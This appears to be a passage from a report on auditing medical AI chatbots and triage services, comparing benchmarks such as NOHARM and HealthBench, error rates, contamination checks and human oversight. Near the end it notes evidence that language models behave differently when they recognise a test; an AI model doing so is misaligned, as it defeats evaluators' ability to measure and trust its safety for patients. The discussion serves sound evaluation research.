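In medicine, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) looked for leaks directly. NOHARM is a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) for advice on medical consultations. In June 2026 the researchers published 30% of the cases and kept the rest private. They then deliberately contaminated two models by putting the published cases and answers in one model's prompt and training the other on them. Both models scored almost perfectly on the published cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems in the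 main evaluation showed this pattern.

This check depends on the private cases staying private, but testing a commercial model means sending it those cases. Wu and colleagues asked the makers of the clinical tools for connections that store no data. One company requested a repeat test because it had been updating its system, and Wu and colleagues show both results. After a tool from Doximity outscored one from its rival OpenEvidence, OpenEvidence's chief executive objected that a rigorous study wouldn't give "AIs with perfect memories" a second try (Lazarus, 2026, *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*).

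A model may already have seen the material behind a private test. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that compares medical benchmarks, has a private set of 312 diagnostic cases, but its researchers adapted them from reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so a model could have learned the original cases and their diagnoses.

Contamination was also a worry with symptom checkers, and new cases solve most of the problem. CARE-Bench, a test of triage advice, restricts access to 134 of its 269 items. Contamination is therefore a reason to discount scores on the old 45 cases, but not to stop testing with written cases.

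### Questions with no right level of urgency

A triage call ends in a disposition, meaning advice on where to seek care and how soon, which an auditor can score. Many of the questions that OpenAI counts as health use, such as how to deal with insurance, don't lead to one. The man who replaced his salt with bromide apparently wanted to know what could replace chloride, so a triage audit would have had no disposition to score.

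*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues that put 222 patient questions to four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and found unsafe answers in 5% to 13% of cases. Those models are old, but the study shows that researchers can judge advice without reducing it to a level of urgency.

NOHARM does this in far more detail, though for doctors' questions. Wu and colleagues started with 4,356 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent electronically to specialists. They turned some of these into 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details to hide the patients' identities. Each case has a list of actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to an emergency department. The lists contain 4,249 actions in total.

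A panel of 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists, rated the actions from 1 to 9, with three physicians rating each one. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counted as an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counted as an error of commission. The physicians used the World Health Organization's definitions of mild, moderate and severe harm, and an error counted as severe only if all three rated it severe.

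Across 20 language models and four AI tools built for clinicians, the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. For comparison, Wu and colleagues found that a doctor who did nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

An omission could count as severe in only 37% of cases, so in the other 63% only a dangerous recommendation could do severe harm. If four fifths of the worst system's 24.6% involved omissions, it left out a vital action in about 20 of every 100 cases, which is more than half of the 37 where there was one to leave out.

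The clinical tools did best as a group. AMBOSS reports that its own clinical tool had the lowest rate, 2.9%. Lazarus reported in July that Doximity's tool came first in a test that included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in severe error rates between the four clinical tools, so their order means little.

None of these figures is an error rate for public triage. A doctor wrote each question for another doctor, using the patient's record, and most of the cases were puzzling but not urgent. The automated grader was also strict, and often counted an action as omitted if the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. Strict marking is arguably fairer for advice to the public than for advice to doctors, because a doctor can supply a missing instruction to come back if a fever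 develops, but a patient at home may not think of it.

Staff in the Dutch test calls made errors of omission, leaving out most of the obligatory questions and much of the home-care advice. The researchers could measure these omissions because they had listed the expected questions and advice beforehand. Most vignette audits of symptom checkers recorded only the diagnosis and disposition. The scored test call is therefore a better template for auditing a chatbot than the vignette audit.

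### How HealthBench scores emergencies and questions

HealthBench's questions are closer to those the public asks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 marking criteria. A language model marks the answers. Each criterion adds or subtracts points, and an answer's score is the share of available points it earns.

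A dangerous answer can still get a good score. If 10 of 40 possible points are for telling the user to call an ambulance, an answer that omits this advice but earns every other point scores 75%.

*Health-SCORE* (2026) lists emergency referrals and context seeking (asking for missing facts) among HealthBench's seven themes. For emergency referrals, doctors sorted conversations into emergencies, non-emergencies and cases that could be either, depending on something the user hadn't mentioned. In the uncertain cases, a model can either explain which circumstances would make the case an emergency or ask for the missing fact. HealthBench can therefore give credit for conditional advice, which a model could not express with the four letters in the ChatGPT Health test.

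You and colleagues asked five models to sort 453 of these conversations in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT Sol recognised 76% of the uncertain cases and misclassified three of 134 non-emergencies as emergencies. But sorting a conversation is easier than answering it well, and the models did much worse at noticing missing facts in CARE-Bench. At 37 points where the model should have asked for more information, GPT Sol chose to ask ten times, GPT Luna four times and Gemini 2.5 Flash never. The researchers had turned off or minimised the models' reasoning, which may have lowered these scores.

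When You and colleagues asked Jev separately whether it had enough information, it flagged 36 of the 37 points where the information was insufficient, but also more than half of the 98 where it was sufficient. A chatbot that asked for more information that often would delay advice to people who needed it quickly. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) deals with this conflict by taking marks off a model that recommends care without asking relevant questions, unless the patient has clear signs of an emergency, such as stroke symptoms.

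Scores for individual themes are harder to find for current chatbots than overall scores. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports them for Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results. On the criteria for accuracy and completeness alone, the summaries earned 62.0% of the points for emergency referrals and 35.2% for context seeking. The context-seeking score may be a poor guide to how chatbots perform, because a search summary isn't a conversation.

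OpenAI's overall scores, adjusted for the length of the answer, are as follows.

| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 49.6 | 51.4 | 53.3 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 20.2 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 32.9 | 38.4 | 44.1 | 54.0 |

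HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that several doctors agreed on, and all four models score about 95 on it. So the same model can look nearly perfect or mediocre depending on the criteria used to score it.

OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for length because long answers can collect points without being more useful. It deducts points for answers over 2,000 characters and adds points for shorter ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 1,514 characters, which earned it 2.9 of its 55.0 points. But in NOHARM, asking general-purpose models for complete answers improved their scores. A developer who shortens answers to raise a HealthBench score could therefore leave out more of what a patient needs.

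HealthBench no longer separates models well. *InclusionMed* ran it on eight models and left it out of its index because their scores were so similar. It kept HealthBench Professional, on which gathering information was the weakest of eight skills for seven of the ten leading models. GPT-6 Astra earned the largest share of the points for this skill, 74.2%, and the median was 66.1%. *InclusionMed* screened 388 benchmarks and kept none that mainly tests help for patients and the public.

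### Nobody to overrule the advice

Overruling their software helped Dutch nurses catch more of the dangerous cases of chest pain, but not of breathlessness. Lazarus reports that American states passed more than a dozen laws on AI in healthcare in 2026, most of which require a human to sign off before an AI-assisted decision reaches a patient. Someone typing symptoms into a chatbot at home usually has no clinician to overrule the chatbot or sign off on its advice.

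Many symptom checkers, like chatbots, give advice without a human check, so their audits are a closer precedent for testing chatbots than audits of nurses. A chatbot's score is comparable with the Dutch software's sensitivity before any override. For a patient choosing between a chatbot and the telephone line, the relevant comparison is with the line's result after override.

A strong reply to this concern is that a human in the middle may discard good advice. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 American doctors wrote plans for six NOHARM cases each and could consult GPT-5.4 on two of them. The plans written with the model's help were better, but they left out many of its appropriate suggestions and still scored lower than leading models working alone. In a comparison by OpenAI, reviewers also found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer warning signs or needed referrals than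 doctors answering the same conversations.

In both studies, the doctors and models worked from the same text. A triage nurse has more information, because the nurse can hear a caller struggling for breath or ask to speak to the patient's wife. A second language model reviewing the first one's advice would still have only what the user had typed, although Wu and colleagues found that review by a different model improved scores by 2.6 percentage points more than self-review.

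### No call back and no known total

A telephone service has the caller's number, so a nurse or doctor can ring back. Researchers can also link its call log to hospital records, as they did in England. A chatbot conversation about chest pain may stop, and nobody is responsible for finding out why. Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*, describes ChatGPT Health's link to medical records as a way to tailor responses, which is different from checking on the user afterwards.

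Outsiders cannot be sure even how many users there are. OpenAI reported more than 230 million weekly health users in June 2026 and more than 300 million in July. The rise could reflect growth or a change in how users were counted.

OpenAI monitors real conversations automatically. It reports that the share of health answers flagged for a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months, but it doesn't give the starting rate. The share could have fallen from 10% to 2.9%, which would leave 29 million flagged answers in every billion, or from 0.1% to 0.029%, which would leave 290,000.

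A monitor for false statements would also miss many errors of omission. In the Oxford study, for example, GPT-4o's advice to lie down in a dark room was dangerous whether or not it contained a false statement.

In practice, the older services often fell short here too, as the gaps in the London call records showed, but a telephone service usually has what it needs to trace a caller.

### Why software can be easier to audit

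Testing software is also much faster and cheaper than making test calls. You et al. put 925 test items to GPT Sol in about eight minutes, for less than a dollar. ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard* lets developers submit a model for automatic testing on medical cases, so an auditor could repeat a whole study after every update.

Researchers also get a complete transcript every time, whereas auditors of telephone services have sometimes had to work without recordings.

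The greatest advantage of testing language models is that researchers can change one detail and keep everything else the same. Two human callers never sound exactly alike, and one caller can't ring the same nurse 16 times unnoticed. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus all 16 versions of the ChatGPT Health messages about asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis without test results. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, while Claude Opus recommended it for seven of the asthma messages and nine of the ketoacidosis messages. To tell whether the patient's details or chance caused that variation, researchers would have to run each version many times, which is feasible with a model.

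Extra runs are no substitute for extra illnesses, however. NOHARM has 1,100 items, but they are 100 cases in 11 versions each, and the correlation between results for the same case is 0.5 to 0.85. By the formula used earlier for test calls, they are worth between

1,100 / (1 + 10 × 0.85) ≈ 116 and 1,100 / (1 + 10 × 0.5) ≈ 183

independent cases. Wu and colleagues allow for this in their margins of error.

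Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which the Dutch centres apparently didn't. An exam-style prompt makes a test easy to recognise, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite evidence that language models behave differently when they recognise one.

The quick tests also usually send messages straight to the model, without the instructions and tools that a company adds to the app people use. When Wu and colleagues tested some clinical products by hand, each scored lower than it had in automated testing. The two rounds took place at different times, so updates may explain some of the gap. An audit meant to protect the public should include at least a sample of conversations typed into the app from an ordinary user's account.
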